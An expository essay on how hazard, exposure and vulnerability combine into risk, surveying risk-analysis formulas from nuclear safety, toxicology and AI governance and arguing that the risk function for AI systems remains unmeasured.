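# How hazard and exposure combine into risk, and why the function is unknown for AI

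## Hazard, exposure, vulnerability and the question of form

Risk analysis is the study of how likely harm is and how bad it would be. Toxicologists, flood engineers, nuclear regulators and insurers all practise it, and most of them work from hazard, exposure and vulnerability. A hazard is something that can cause harm. Exposure is whoever or whatever the hazard can reach, and how often or how long it reaches them. Vulnerability is how easily or how badly the exposed people and things come to harm. A mathematical function combines the three into an estimate of harm. Researchers in several fields have measured that function or found physical or biological grounds for it, but nobody has done so for artificial intelligence (AI). Developers can test what a model can do and count how many people use it, but they have no tested rule for how much more harm follows when the model becomes more capable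 or gains users.

*On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981) uses an ocean crossing as an example. The ocean is the hazard. Someone who crosses it in a rowboat runs a great risk, while a passenger crossing the same ocean on the liner Queen Elizabeth runs a small one. The passengers and the hours they spend at sea are the exposure, and the boat largely determines their vulnerability. However high the waves are, a person who stays ashore has no exposure and therefore no risk of drowning at sea.

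The United Nations uses much the same vocabulary for disasters, with "capacity" (a community's means of coping) as a fourth component. It defines disaster risk as potential loss over a period, determined "probabilistically as a function of hazard, exposure, vulnerability and capacity". The definition does not specify the function, which is fine for a glossary, but anyone who wants to calculate risk needs to know it.

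### Risk as a list of scenarios

Analysts have found "risk" harder to define than its components. Kaplan recalled in *The Words of Risk Analysis* (1997) that the Society for Risk Analysis, when it was new, set up a committee to define the word. After four years of work, the committee suggested that each author define it in his own way. Aven (2010) lists several competing definitions, including expected loss, expected disutility, and a measure of the probability and severity of adverse effects.

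Kaplan and Garrick's own proposal was that anyone who asks about a risk is asking three questions. What can happen? How likely is it? If it does happen, what are the consequences? Each answer is a triplet (sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ), made up of a scenario, its probability and the damage it does, and the risk is the whole set:

R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}

Suppose a boat with twenty people aboard has a 2% chance of losing one person overboard and a 0.1% chance of sinking and killing everyone. Multiplying probability by the number of deaths gives 0.02 expected deaths for each scenario. This average is called "expected harm", and it doesn't distinguish losing one person from losing all twenty. Kaplan and Garrick objected to treating such scenarios as equal, so they preferred to speak of probability *and* consequence instead of probability *times* consequence. They draw a curve from the list of scenarios, which for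 this boat would show a 2.1% chance of at least one death and a 0.1% chance of twenty. The average is still useful, and engineers commonly express it in units such as euros per year, as TU Delft's *Definition of Risk* explains.

The triplets can also be used to separate hazard from risk. Removing the probabilities leaves the pairs {(sᵢ, xᵢ)}, which Kaplan and Garrick call the hazard. These pairs describe what could go wrong and how bad it would be, but not how likely it is.

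All this defines the format of the answer, but not how to calculate the numbers. If storms become twice as violent, or twice as many people go to sea, we have to work out new probabilities and losses. A risk function is any rule for calculating them from hazard, exposure and vulnerability.

### Three meanings of "hazard"

The word "hazard" has three senses across fields. In everyday use, and in Kaplan and Garrick's, a hazard is a source of harm, such as an ocean or a volcano. Specialists in floods and earthquakes often mean the intensity of that source at a given place (the depth of the water, the strength of the shaking) and how often it occurs. The United Nations terminology characterises every hazard by its location, intensity, frequency and probability. An analyst who includes the yearly chance of a flood in "hazard" and then multiplies by the probability of a flood counts that probability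 twice.

Survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies the time until an event such as death or mechanical failure, uses "hazard" in another sense. Its hazard rate, h(t) = f(t)/S(t), is the rate at which the event occurs among those still unaffected at time t, where f(t) is the density of events and S(t) is the share still unaffected. If light bulbs fail at a constant hazard rate of 0.1 per year, 63% of them have failed after ten years; at 0.2 per year, 86% have. A hazard rate describes outcomes, so medical researchers who find that a drug halved the hazard rate of death have measured what happened to patients. Halving the depth of a flood changes an input, and engineers still have to find out how much that reduces the damage to houses. It is safest to keep "hazard" for the source, to treat intensity as a property of the source, and to write "hazard rate" in full.

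### An unknown number and an unknown form

Suppose an analyst knows that harm is proportional to exposure, L = c × e, but does not know the constant c. The analyst can work out c from one good observation, and even before making it knows that doubling the exposure doubles the harm.

When the shape of an equation is unknown, data may not be enough to determine it. Kaplan gave the example of dose-response curves, which relate the dose of a substance to the fraction of animals that fall ill. Much of the long-running controversy over these curves is about low doses, where the curve might be concave, convex or straight. Testing a hundred mice cannot settle the question, because if none falls ill, the true fraction could still be anywhere from zero to about 3% (at 95% confidence), and curves of all three shapes fit within that range.

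Kaplan and Garrick treat the form of the curve as one more uncertain quantity, by spreading probability over a set of possible curves. The method's quality depends on which curves the analyst includes. An analyst who includes only straight lines, even of every possible slope, has ruled out a threshold without any evidence against one.

How much harm results when hazard and exposure both double depends on the function that combines them. In an invented example, a thousand people face a hazard of intensity 10 on some scale, and 100 of them come to harm each year. Many functions fit that observation exactly, including the three below. With the product, the share of people who come to harm rises in proportion to intensity. With the threshold, nobody comes to harm until the intensity passes 8, after which the share climbs steeply. With the saturating curve, a weak hazard does most of the damage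 that a strong one would.

| Function | Share harmed at intensity h | Now (h = 10; 1,000 people) | Both doubled | Both halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product | 0.01 × h | 100 | 400 | 25 |
| Threshold | 0 up to h = 8, then 0.05 × (h − 8) | 100 | 1,200 | 0 |
| Saturating | 0.11 × h / (h + 1) | 100 | 210 | 46 |

The same doubling multiplies the harm by 4, by 12 or by 2.1. The threshold result depends heavily on the starting point. If the intensity had gone from 3 to 6, nothing would have changed. Counting the present victims more carefully would not help to choose between the rows, because all three give the same figure for the present. An observation at a second intensity would help a good deal, because at intensity 20 the share harmed is 20%, 60% or about 10.5%, depending on the row.

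The form of the function also determines which remedy is worthwhile. Halving the exposure alone reduces the harm to 50 in every row. Halving the hazard alone reduces it to 50 with the product, to zero with the threshold, and only to 92 with the saturating curve. The table simplifies the problem by treating exposure as a plain multiplier, but harm can rise faster or slower than exposure. Doubling the number of people in a crowd can more than double the crush injuries, while doubling the number of thieves does not double the loss if there is only one painting to steal.

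### The same terms applied to AI

*AI-Related Risk* (Zanotti, Chiffi and Schiaffonati, 2024) applies the disaster vocabulary to AI more or less directly, with examples that each emphasize a different component. Hazard dominates in a system that looks for skin cancer, because a missed cancer can kill. Exposure dominates in recommender systems, which choose what people see on online platforms, because they may do little damage to any one person but reach an enormous number of people. Social robots for older people or for children with autism mostly commit social blunders in small, controlled settings, and the main concern is the users' vulnerability. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, fit no single example and are called "multi-hazard systems" in the paper, since one model can contribute to a misdiagnosis, a bad investment and a piece of malware.

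They also hold that there is no risk unless all three components are present, so the risk function must equal zero whenever any component does. This constraint excludes simple addition but little else. The familiar shorthand Risk = Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability meets it, as do the minimum of the three components and all three rows of the table.

Zanotti and colleagues offer the decomposition as a way to find remedies, not as a new definition of risk, and it works well for that purpose. Regulators can keep language models out of critical uses, developers can limit the number of users at first, and both can prioritize protecting vulnerable groups. But Zanotti and colleagues caution that some harms may emerge only when a whole society uses a system, so a limited release could miss them. The risk function at low exposure may therefore be a poor guide to its shape at high exposure.

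The IPCC, the United Nations' climate panel, treats risk as the result of interactions among hazard, vulnerability and exposure, shaped by responses. *AI Risk Assessment* (Novelli, Casolari and colleagues, 2024) applies this scheme to a 2023 draft of the European Union's AI Act, which sorts AI systems into tiers of risk and regulates the higher tiers more strictly. Novelli and colleagues argue that the draft set a system's tier largely by its field of use, and they propose letting the same system's tier vary with the circumstances.

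Novelli and colleagues split each component of risk into "drivers" and distinguish three ways in which drivers combine. Drivers aggregate when they arise separately and jointly affect the risk. They compound when the combination has an effect of its own, as with unrepresentative data and an overfitted model (one that has learned the quirks of its training examples). They cascade when one sets off another, as when a model's opacity makes it unpredictable and then unmanageable. Novelli and colleagues do not define aggregating as addition or compounding as multiplication. They do write risk as hazard divided by safeguards, which is their rendering of the traditional idea behind the Act. Kaplan and Garrick had earlier given the same ratio as a symbolic expression. Read literally, the ratio makes risk proportional to hazard, but neither paper offers evidence for that relationship.

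A later version, *Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights* (Ferrigno, Rotolo and colleagues, 2025), goes a little further. Its example is a system that courts might use to predict reoffending. The hazards are opacity and poor training data, and the things exposed include equality and the right to a defence. Ethnicity, education and economic conditions make some defendants more vulnerable, and governance measures are the response. More hazard drivers or weaker responses raise the likelihood of harm, while a more intense hazard or greater vulnerability raises its severity. An assessor therefore knows the direction of each effect but must judge its size and shape.

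Article 3(2) of the AI Act, as Zanotti and colleagues quote it, defines risk as the "combination" of the probability of harm and its severity. The wording does not specify a form, since multiplication is one combination and Kaplan and Garrick's list is another. Zanotti and colleagues object instead that two numbers are not enough for assessing and reducing a risk. The same probability and severity could come from a dangerous system with few users or a milder one that reaches frail people, and the remedies would differ.

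However one combines the components, a capability (what a model can do when well prompted and equipped) is a source of risk and not itself a risk. A model that can write working malware is a hazard, and the risk depends on who can use it, whose computers they can reach and how well those computers are defended. The capability is the same whether the developer keeps the model in-house or publishes it for anyone to download. Keeping it in-house lowers the exposure but doesn't remove it, since the developer's own staff and networks remain within reach. If a model's score on a hacking test doubles, that is evidence about the hazard, but nobody can convert it into an estimate of harm without a risk function.

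### What it takes to specify a risk function

The invented example came with four things that an analyst of AI has to go out and find.

One requirement for AI is a hazard scale whose steps correspond to something about harm, as intensities 10 and 20 did in the table and as one and two metres of floodwater do. Zanotti, Chiffi and Schiaffonati (2024) point out in *AI-related Risk and Uncertainty* that general-purpose models make this hard because people can turn them to tasks their makers never planned. Listing all the malfunctions and misuses in advance is difficult, let alone grading them.

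The analyst also needs a unit of exposure. The table's unit was people, but for an AI system one could count users, conversations, connected machines, or people who never use the system but receive fraudulent emails it helped write. These counts can change independently. If existing users hold twice as many conversations, the number of users stays the same, and the number of fraud victims may or may not change.

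Estimating the function also requires observed responses, such as the hundred people who came to harm, preferably at more than one level of hazard and exposure. The sources disagree about what to do when such data are missing. Kaplan and Garrick think probability is meant for scarce data, since they define it as a degree of belief, which any amount of evidence can inform. Zanotti and colleagues argue that some uncertainty cannot be given meaningful numbers. For example, anyone can foresee that somebody will trick a model into writing malware, but it is unclear how to assign a probability to that before wide release. Kaplan and Garrick seem right that a decision-maker is better off with an honest degree of belief than with no estimate, but a degree of belief about one scenario does not show how risk varies with hazard and exposure.

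Finally, the relationship has to stay stable long enough to be useful. Kaplan and Garrick deal with scenarios nobody has thought of by adding an "other" category to the list and asking how much reassurance the years without such an event provide. They can provide a lot for power plants, because after 1,000 plant-years without an event, a rate above roughly three per thousand plant-years is hard to believe. After one year without an event from a new AI model, the same calculation rules out only rates above about three a year. When the developer replaces the model or users find a new purpose for it, part of that record no longer applies.

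## Multiplying factors: identities, chains and dependence

Analysts usually combine hazard, exposure and vulnerability by multiplying them, and AI safety researchers have adopted both the terms and the multiplication. In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) write Risk = Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability, but they call the equation "notional" and say the multiplication sign "merely indicates interaction". They use the equation to classify ways to reduce risk. A chemical company can reduce the risk of leaks by using less dangerous substances (hazard), building its plant far from towns (exposure) or giving workers protective clothing (vulnerability). Similarly, they say, alignment research makes AI systems less hazardous, monitoring reduces exposure to their hazards, and robustness research makes systems less vulnerable to attacks and unusual situations.

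Sorting remedies doesn't require arithmetic. A safety manager can prefer the milder chemical without knowing whether half the toxicity means half the injuries. But Hendrycks and Mazeika also divide the product by "ability to cope". Because existential catastrophes are permanent by definition, they conclude from the equation that the risk is "limitlessly great". That follows only if the division is literal and the ability to cope is zero. If the signs only mean that the factors interact, one could just as well subtract the ability to cope, and the same facts would give a finite risk.

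### A product that is always true

Probability theory has a product in which the multiplication sign means exactly what it says. For a single task given to an AI system, let F be the event that the system fails, H the event that the failure harms someone, and S the size of the harm. Then

expected loss = P(F) × P(H | F) × E[S | H, F]

where the bar means "given" and E is an average. Suppose an AI agent handles 10,000 refund requests in a month and gets 100 of them wrong. The company's checks catch 95 of the errors, and the other five cost customers $1,000 altogether. The three factors are 0.01, 0.05 and $200, and their product is 10 cents per request.

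Written as fractions, the calculation is 100/10,000 × 5/100 × $1,000/5. Each numerator cancels the next denominator, leaving $1,000 divided by 10,000 requests. The equation is therefore always true under its definitions, and for the same reason it predicts nothing by itself. Suppose the developer halves the number of errors. If the checks still miss 5% of them, the loss halves too. But if the developer removed only blatant errors that the checks were already catching, five of the remaining 50 still get through, the second factor doubles to 0.10, and customers lose as much as before. The identity holds in both cases, so the company can only find out which one it is in by measuring.

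*Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (Srivastava and Sah, 2026) proves a version of this identity in which the second factor depends on the level of automation, A, a number from 0 to 1. The proof assumes that harm requires a failure and that the probability of failure does not depend on A. Srivastava and Sah acknowledge that the second assumption may not hold, for instance when an automated system handles more decisions and so encounters more unusual cases.

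*R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), a proposed method for deciding whether to deploy an AI system, drops both assumptions. Every factor refers to one complete configuration of model, tools, permissions and checks. The method has separate calculations for harm from a system that works exactly as intended and for harm from misuse. The misuse term multiplies the probability of an attempt by the probability of success and the average severity, much like the threat × vulnerability × consequence formula used by security analysts. Srivastava warns that the number of attempts depends on the system and its controls.

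One of the factors still contains the unknown function from the previous section. Srivastava and Sah define an elasticity as the percentage rise in expected loss for a 1% rise in automation. They expect it to be higher for surgical robots than for content recommendations, because a surgical cut can't be undone. They have no measured value for either and leave estimation to future work.

Srivastava and Sah's worked example shows how easily one can fill in the factors without measuring them. On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost $440 million in 45 minutes after it installed software with a configuration error that reactivated old code. Srivastava and Sah put the automation level at about 0.9, use 0.9 for the probability that a failure does harm, and estimate the most the firm could have lost at $500 million. They solve $440 million ≈ P(F) × 0.9 × $500 million to get P(F) ≈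 0.98, which they describe as near-certain failure per deployment.

This treats a single realised loss as if it were an average over many deployments. By the same reasoning, a lottery winner who took the jackpot as the expected value of a ticket would conclude that nearly every ticket wins. The result also depends heavily on the guessed maximum. P(F) is 0.81 if the maximum is $600 million, but 1.09 if it is $450 million, and a probability cannot exceed 1. Srivastava and Sah also estimate that stronger human oversight would have cut the expected loss to about $74 million, but that estimate assumes a 0.15 probability that a failure does harm. The case illustrates how the factors combine but gives no evidence about their sizes.

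The middle factor can in principle be measured by forcing failures with a control on and off and counting how many do harm. In a hypothetical example of Srivastava's, 12 of 40 failures do harm without the control and 1 of 80 with it. These counts suggest that the control lets through about 4% of the harm, but the samples are small. Dividing the upper confidence limit for the rate with the control by the lower limit for the rate without it supports only the weaker claim that at most 41% gets through. Showing that a probability is small also takes many trials. At 95% confidence, it takes 299 trials without a failure to show that the rate is below 1%, and 2,995 to show that it is below 0.1%.

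### Averages that move together

Another common mistake is to average each factor separately and multiply the averages. Suppose half of a factory's staff work 10 hours a week at a machine that causes 0.019 minor injuries per hour, and the other half work 2 hours a week at a safer machine that causes 0.001 per hour. The first group suffers 0.19 injuries per person per week and the second 0.002, so the true mean is 0.096. Multiplying the average hours worked (6) by the average injury rate (0.010 per hour) gives only 0.060.

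The difference comes from the covariance, which measures how far two quantities rise and fall together:

mean of (hours × rate) = mean hours × mean rate + covariance

Each group's hours differ from the mean by 4 and its injury rate by 0.009, in the same direction, so the covariance is 4 × 0.009 = 0.036. Adding that to 0.060, the product of the averages, gives the correct mean of 0.096. If the groups swapped machines, the averages and their product would stay the same, but the covariance would be −0.036 and the true mean would be 0.024.

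Averaging the injury rate over hours instead of over groups corrects the calculation. The two groups together have 0.192 injuries in 12 hours, or 0.016 per hour, and 6 × 0.016 is 0.096. This is the identity again, with the second factor properly conditioned on exposure. But 0.016 is neither machine's injury rate, so it is a poor basis for prediction. Suppose average exposure rises from 6 hours to 11. The corrected product predicts 0.176 injuries per person. The true figure is 0.191 if all the extra hours go to the dangerous machine, and 0.101 if they all go to the safer one.

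The only real fix is to calculate each group's harm separately and then add up the results. An AI company would make the factory's mistake if it multiplied average hours of use by average harm per hour when its heaviest users were also its most vulnerable.

### The reactor study

Nuclear engineers spent about twenty years trying to calculate the probability of an accident from a chain of smaller events, as Bartel (2016) recounts in *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study*. In the late 1940s, a committee of the US Atomic Energy Commission had set safe distances with a simple formula. The empty zone around a reactor, in miles, was 0.01 times the square root of its power in kilowatts, so a 250-megawatt reactor at Hanford, the plutonium site in Washington State, needed five miles. The committee said it was being cautious because it knew so little, but the formula soon proved unworkable even at Hanford.

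In 1953 the statistics director at General Electric, which ran the site, proposed instead to treat a disaster as the end of a chain of small malfunctions and mistakes, estimate the probability of each link, and combine the probabilities. Eight months later the company gave up on estimating realistic accident probabilities. Its staff could not imagine all the paths to failure, and neither the statisticians nor the engineers knew both the statistics and the reactors.

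The fault tree, which the nuclear industry borrowed from the Minuteman missile programme, eventually made the calculation feasible. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), better known by its report number WASH-1400, was the first full-scale application to nuclear power. Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology directed the study, which took 60 people three years and cost about four million dollars. No reactor of the type under study had melted its fuel in some 200 reactor-years of commercial operation, so the team had to estimate the risks instead of counting accidents. By the calculation used earlier for plants without accidents, that record rules out only melt rates above about one in 67 per reactor-year.

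The study used two kinds of diagram. An event tree starts with something going wrong and follows what could happen next. Suppose a large pipe breaks and a reactor loses its cooling water. Operators can stop the chain reaction, but radioactive decay keeps heating the fuel, so the emergency cooling has to work. If it fails, the core melts, and the timing of any radioactive release then depends on how long the containment building holds. The tree branches at each point where a system can work or fail. With invented numbers, if such a pipe breaks once in 1,000 years, the emergency cooling fails one time in 100, and the building fails early in one melt out of ten, an early release happens once in a million years. Multiplying along a branch is an identity of the same kind as before, as long as each probability is conditional on everything earlier in the branch.

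The one in 100 for emergency cooling comes from a fault tree, which starts with a failure and works backwards to its causes. Suppose the cooling fails if both of its pumps fail, or if a valve that they share sticks. An AND gate joins the pumps, since both must fail. If each fails with probability 0.05, independently of the other, multiplying gives 0.0025. An OR gate then joins the pumps to the valve, since either problem is enough. Its formula is

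1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

which takes the probability that both parts work and subtracts it from one. With 0.0025 for the pumps and 0.0075 for the valve, the result is just under 0.01. Adding the two would give almost the same answer here, but it would go badly wrong for large probabilities. Two independent faults with a probability of 0.5 each give 0.75, not certainty.

The study combined thousands of such pieces to estimate the chance of a core melt at about one in 20,000 per reactor-year. It estimated that an average American's yearly chance of dying in an accident at any of 100 plants was one in five billion, compared with one in 4,000 for motor vehicle accidents. The study gave its uncertainty as a factor of five either way for the probabilities and a factor of four for the number of deaths.

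Doubts about the method predated the study. Stephen Hanauer, a technical adviser at the Atomic Energy Commission, had written that analysts could not yet be sure of covering every way a plant might fail, and that he doubted they had adequate failure data. Bartel recounts that NASA had tried fault trees in the 1960s and was backing away from them as the nuclear industry began to use them.

In 1977 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission set up a review group under Harold Lewis, which reported in September 1978. The group could not tell whether the core-melt estimate was too high or too low, but it was sure that the error range was too narrow. The Commission then withdrew any past endorsement of the study's executive summary and agreed that the study's peer review had been inadequate. The Union of Concerned Scientists, which is critical of plant risk studies in general, has also objected that these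 studies assume plant workers make far fewer mistakes than operating experience shows.

In 1979 part of the core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The study had expected the number of American plants to grow from about 50 to 100 by 1980. If growth was on that path, the industry had accumulated roughly 400 to 600 reactor-years by the time of the accident. At the study's estimate of one melt per 20,000 reactor-years, the chance of any melt in that time was 2 to 3%. At the pessimistic end of the study's range, it was 10 to 14%. The estimate therefore looks optimistic, but one accident is too little evidence to say by how much.

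The Three Mile Island accident nevertheless restored the study's credibility, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, because the study had identified key safety weaknesses that led to it. Drawing the tree can show engineers where a plant is weak even when they don't trust the total at the top. Gaps in the tree affect the total more than they affect this use, because a missing branch can only make the total too low.

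### Barriers that fail together

The AND gate calculation multiplied the probabilities of the two pump failures, assuming that the failures were independent. In general, the probability that both pumps fail is P(first fails) × P(second fails | first fails). The second factor can be much larger than the second pump's ordinary failure probability, because both pumps may lose power at once or the same technician may have fitted both wrongly. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's reactor study has an appendix on these "common mode failures", with techniques for setting bounds on them.

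If three barriers each fail with probability 0.01 and their failures are independent, all three fail together with probability 0.01³, or one in a million. If instead 10% of each barrier's failures come from a shared cause that disables all three, that cause has a probability of 0.001. The barriers' separate failures add only (0.009)³, less than one in a million, so the total is about one in 1,000. Hendrycks and Mazeika count reliability in "nines" (99.9% is three nines), and by that count the shared cause reduces the system from six nines to three. A test of any single barrier would show no change.

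The shared cause changes the form of the function as well as its result. With three independent barriers, halving each failure probability makes the combined failure eight times rarer. If the shared cause still accounts for 10% of each barrier's failures, the same halving makes the combined failure only about twice as rare, so the relationship is nearly linear instead of cubic. A fourth barrier exposed to the same cause adds almost no protection. At Fukushima in 2011, a single tsunami flooded the backup generators of several reactors, and three cores melted.

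Even without knowing how strongly two failures depend on each other, we can set limits on the probability that both occur. It can't exceed the smaller of the two individual probabilities, and it can't fall below their sum minus one, or below zero. In Srivastava's example, controls that fail with probabilities 0.1 and 0.2 fail together between 0% and 10% of the time, whereas assuming independence gives 2%. For the three barriers, the upper limit is one in 100, which is ten thousand times the result under independence, although both results use the same failure probability for each barrier.

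Many parts of an AI system could fail together, such as two copies of one model that check each other's work. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) recommend adapting event and fault trees to AI and find that published attempts to quantify AI risk tend to overlook dependence between events. For example, in a discussion of *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, the modellers acknowledge that their attack models treat all parameters as independent.

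Another obstacle is breaking an AI system into parts with stable failure rates. An engineer can divide a power grid into generators, lines and breakers, look up how often each fails, and combine the numbers. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) argue that nobody can divide a neural network this way, and that its failure rates change because developers retrain it and the system may find routes to failure that no one put in the tree. They still trace a path from the system to the harm, but ask assessors for broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, instead of exact probabilities. That seems a sensible compromise, but it doesn't solve the dependence problem, since a wrong assumption about whether three barriers fail independently can shift the answer by three orders of magnitude.

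### Does every factor have to be present?

Zanotti and colleagues require risk to be zero whenever hazard, exposure or vulnerability is zero, and a product meets that requirement. Multiplying narrower factors is harder to justify. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, a preprint from October 2026, Sienicki and Sienicki consider capability, autonomy, access to outside systems, persistence and several others. Multiplying them all would make each one necessary for catastrophe, and they argue that this needs a separate justification for each pathway. For example, a system with no direct access to outside tools can still do damage if people act on what it writes, and a single action can have lasting effects even if the system stops running straight afterwards.

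As an illustration, they offer a score that rises along an S-shaped curve:

ρ = σ(b₀ + Σ bᵢzᵢ + Σ bᵢⱼzᵢzⱼ), where σ(u) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵘ)

Each z is a factor such as autonomy or access. The second sum runs over pairs of factors, so that two together can count for more than they do separately. The function σ squeezes the result into the range between 0 and 1. For an invented case with two factors, let b₀ = −4, let each factor have a coefficient of 2, and let the pair have a coefficient of 4:

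| Autonomy | Access | Product | S-shaped score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.12 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.98 |

The two columns are close in the middle row, so an observation there would hardly distinguish between them. They differ most for systems with a lot of one factor and less of the other. With full autonomy and no access, the product gives zero risk, while the S-shaped curve gives a score six times its starting value.

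Sienicki and Sienicki say that they have calibrated neither the form nor the coefficients of their formula, and that the score is not a probability. Calibrating it would take a lot of data, because their seven variables for catastrophes caused by an autonomous, misaligned system give the formula 29 coefficients (one constant, seven single terms and 21 pairs). The formula also has the opposite defect to the product's, because its score never reaches zero. A model that nobody ever switched on would get a positive score unless the analyst ruled that case out separately, as they say one must when an outcome is impossible.

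Event trees may provide a simpler answer to the objection. Every step within a branch is necessary, because the branch consists of exactly those steps, so multiplying the factors is correct. Harm that arises another way belongs on another branch. If people can carry out a model's harmful advice, that is a second pathway, with its own factors and no term for tool access. The analyst then combines the pathways, allowing for overlap, but can include only those that somebody has thought of.

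### Multiplying ranks

All these calculations need numbers that one can meaningfully multiply. Many risk assessments use ranks instead. An assessor rates likelihood from 1 to 4 and severity from 1 to 4, then multiplies. The ratings are ordinal, which means that a 4 is higher than a 2 but not necessarily twice as high. The chip maker NVIDIA, which also develops AI models, uses such a scheme. Simkin, Pope and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier AI Risk Assessment*, NVIDIA's own account of it, give every hazard a score from 1 to 64:

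Risk = frequency × (duration + speed of onset) × (detectability + predictability)

Frequency runs from 1 for a very low probability to 4 for a high one. The other four attributes each score 0.5, 1 or 2. A hazard that is permanent, strikes instantly and occurs at random because of hidden faults scores 2 on all four. If its probability is very low, its total score is 1 × 4 × 4 = 16. A hazard that is just as hard to detect and predict, but brief and gradual in its effects, also scores 16 if its probability is high (4 × 1 × 4).

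Nothing in the scheme justifies calling these two hazards equal. The 4 assigned to "high" only places it above "medium", which scores 3, and 3.5 or 5 would do the same. With 5, the frequent hazard scores 20 and ranks above the permanent one, while with 3.5 it scores 14 and ranks below. The ranking therefore depends on an arbitrary choice of numbers. Simkin and colleagues concede that the exact size of a score offers little insight and say that comparing scores across models and types of risk is far more valuable, but changing the numbers can reverse those comparisons.

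The severity part of the score counts how long the harm lasts and how fast it starts, but not how many people it affects. The template for documenting a risk, which concerns disinformation, shows a score of 49 before safeguards and 5 afterwards. No combination of the published levels gives 49 (the nearest is 48). The scale has no unit of risk, so the drop from 49 to 5 doesn't mean that risk fell by 90%, though a reader could easily take it that way.

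Multiplying likelihood and severity ranks can be wrong even when the ranks are carefully defined. Suppose each step in either rank stands for a factor of ten. An event with likelihood 4 and severity 1 then has the same expected loss as one with likelihood 2 and severity 3, because the two-step drop in likelihood offsets the two-step rise in severity. Multiplying the ranks gives different scores, 4 and 6. On such a scale the assessor should add the ranks, which gives 5 for both events.

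Risk matrices, the coloured grids that plot likelihood against impact, have a related problem. *A Cautionary Note on Qualitative Risk Ranking of Homeland Security Threats* warns that a matrix can reverse the true order when the least likely events have the largest impact, which is common in assessments of terrorism. Suppose likelihood and impact each run from 0 to 1, and anything above 0.5 counts as high. A threat with 0.375 on both is low on both, and its expected loss is 0.14. A threat with a likelihood of 0.6 and an impact of 0.15 ranks higher in the matrix because its likelihood is high, but its expected loss is only 0.09. The same reversal happens whenever each threat's likelihood and impact add up to 0.75, and one threat is low on both while the other has a high likelihood.

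*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) recommends replacing ranks with measured ranges, probability distributions and ratio scales, on which zero means none and four is twice two. This is good advice when the measurements exist. When they don't, assessors can limit themselves to operations that are valid for ranks. For example, in its preliminary assessment, NVIDIA rates a model from 1 to 5 on its use, capabilities and autonomy and takes the highest of the three. This method assumes that a 3 for autonomy is comparable to a 3 for use, but not that a 4 is twice a 2. Srivastava forbids multiplying ordinal ratings and suggests estimating the probability that harm reaches a given level or worse. An assessor might report a 2% chance per year of harm at level 3 or above, so that only the probabilities are multiplied and the levels remain ranks.

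## Dose-response curves in toxicology and radiation protection

Toxicologists can weigh out a dose and count how many animals fall ill, so they don't have to rate a hazard from 1 to 4. A dose measures how much of a hazard reached the body, so it combines hazard and exposure in one number. Researchers have tested dose-response curves for longer and on more subjects than most other risk functions, but they still disagree about the effects of low doses, which are the doses most people receive.

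In a typical experiment, a toxicologist divides animals at random into groups and gives each group a different dose, with one group getting none. Suppose each group has 50 rats, and tumours appear in 5 rats at dose 0, 6 at dose 10, 9 at dose 30 and 25 at dose 100. The undosed group shows that about 10% of the rats would have had tumours anyway. At dose 100, half have them, so the excess risk is 40 percentage points.

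The toxicologist then picks a formula, and a computer finds the constants that make the observed counts most probable. The resulting curve is smooth, but the data behind it are imprecise. With 9 tumours in 50 rats, the true rate at dose 30 could be from about 10% to 31% (at 95% confidence). Several formulas will usually produce curves that fit within those margins.

### Tolerances and hits

The table lists the main forms, where d is the dose and Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below z. The formulas leave out background illness.

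| Form | Probability of harm | At low doses |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 0 up to T, then k(d − T) | Zero |
| Linear no-threshold | kd | Proportional to d |
| Probit | Φ((ln d − μ)/σ) | Eventually falls faster than any power of d |
| Logit | 1/(1 + e^−(a + b ln d)) | Proportional to dᵇ |
| Hill | M × dⁿ/(Kⁿ + dⁿ) | Proportional to dⁿ |
| One-hit | 1 − e^(−rd) | Proportional to d |

A threshold makes sense when the body can repair or clear the damage up to a certain dose, while the linear form makes sense when even the smallest dose has some chance of starting the disease.

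The probit and logit forms assume that each individual has a tolerance, a dose above which it falls ill. The height of the curve at any dose is the share of individuals whose tolerance lies below it. The curve is a probit if the logarithms of the tolerances follow a normal distribution, and a logit if they follow a logistic distribution, which is similar but has fatter tails. A population can therefore have a smooth curve even if every individual in it has a threshold. Engineers use the same reasoning for the "fragility curves" of buildings in earthquakes.

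The probit and logit curves are hard to tell apart in an experiment. With suitable constants, both give 10% harmed at dose 10, 50% at dose 100 and 90% at dose 1,000. But at dose 0.1, the probit gives about 60 cases per million and the logit about 1,370.

The Hill curve comes from chemistry. If n molecules of a drug must bind to a receptor together, the share of receptors occupied at equilibrium is dⁿ/(Kⁿ + dⁿ), where d is the dose and K is the dose that fills half of them. The Hill curve multiplies this share by M, the largest possible response. When M is 1, it is algebraically the same as the logit, with b = n. So we can't tell from a good fit whether the curve comes from molecules binding to receptors or from individuals differing in tolerance.

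Microbiologists use the one-hit form for infections. Suppose each swallowed microbe has a probability r of surviving and multiplying, independently of the others, and that one success is enough to cause an infection. Someone who swallows exactly N microbes escapes with probability (1 − r)ᴺ. If a glass of water contains d microbes on average, scattered at random, the number in any one glass follows a Poisson distribution. The chance of escape is then the average over all possible numbers:

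Σ (e⁻ᵈ dᴺ/N!) × (1 − r)ᴺ = e⁻ᵈ × e^(d(1 − r)) = e^(−rd)

The probability of infection is 1 − e^(−rd), where d is the average dose and r is the probability that a single microbe causes infection. With r = 0.01, the probability of infection is about 1% at an average dose of 1 microbe, 9.5% at 10 and 63% at 100. The curve starts almost straight and flattens as more of the additional microbes reach people already infected.

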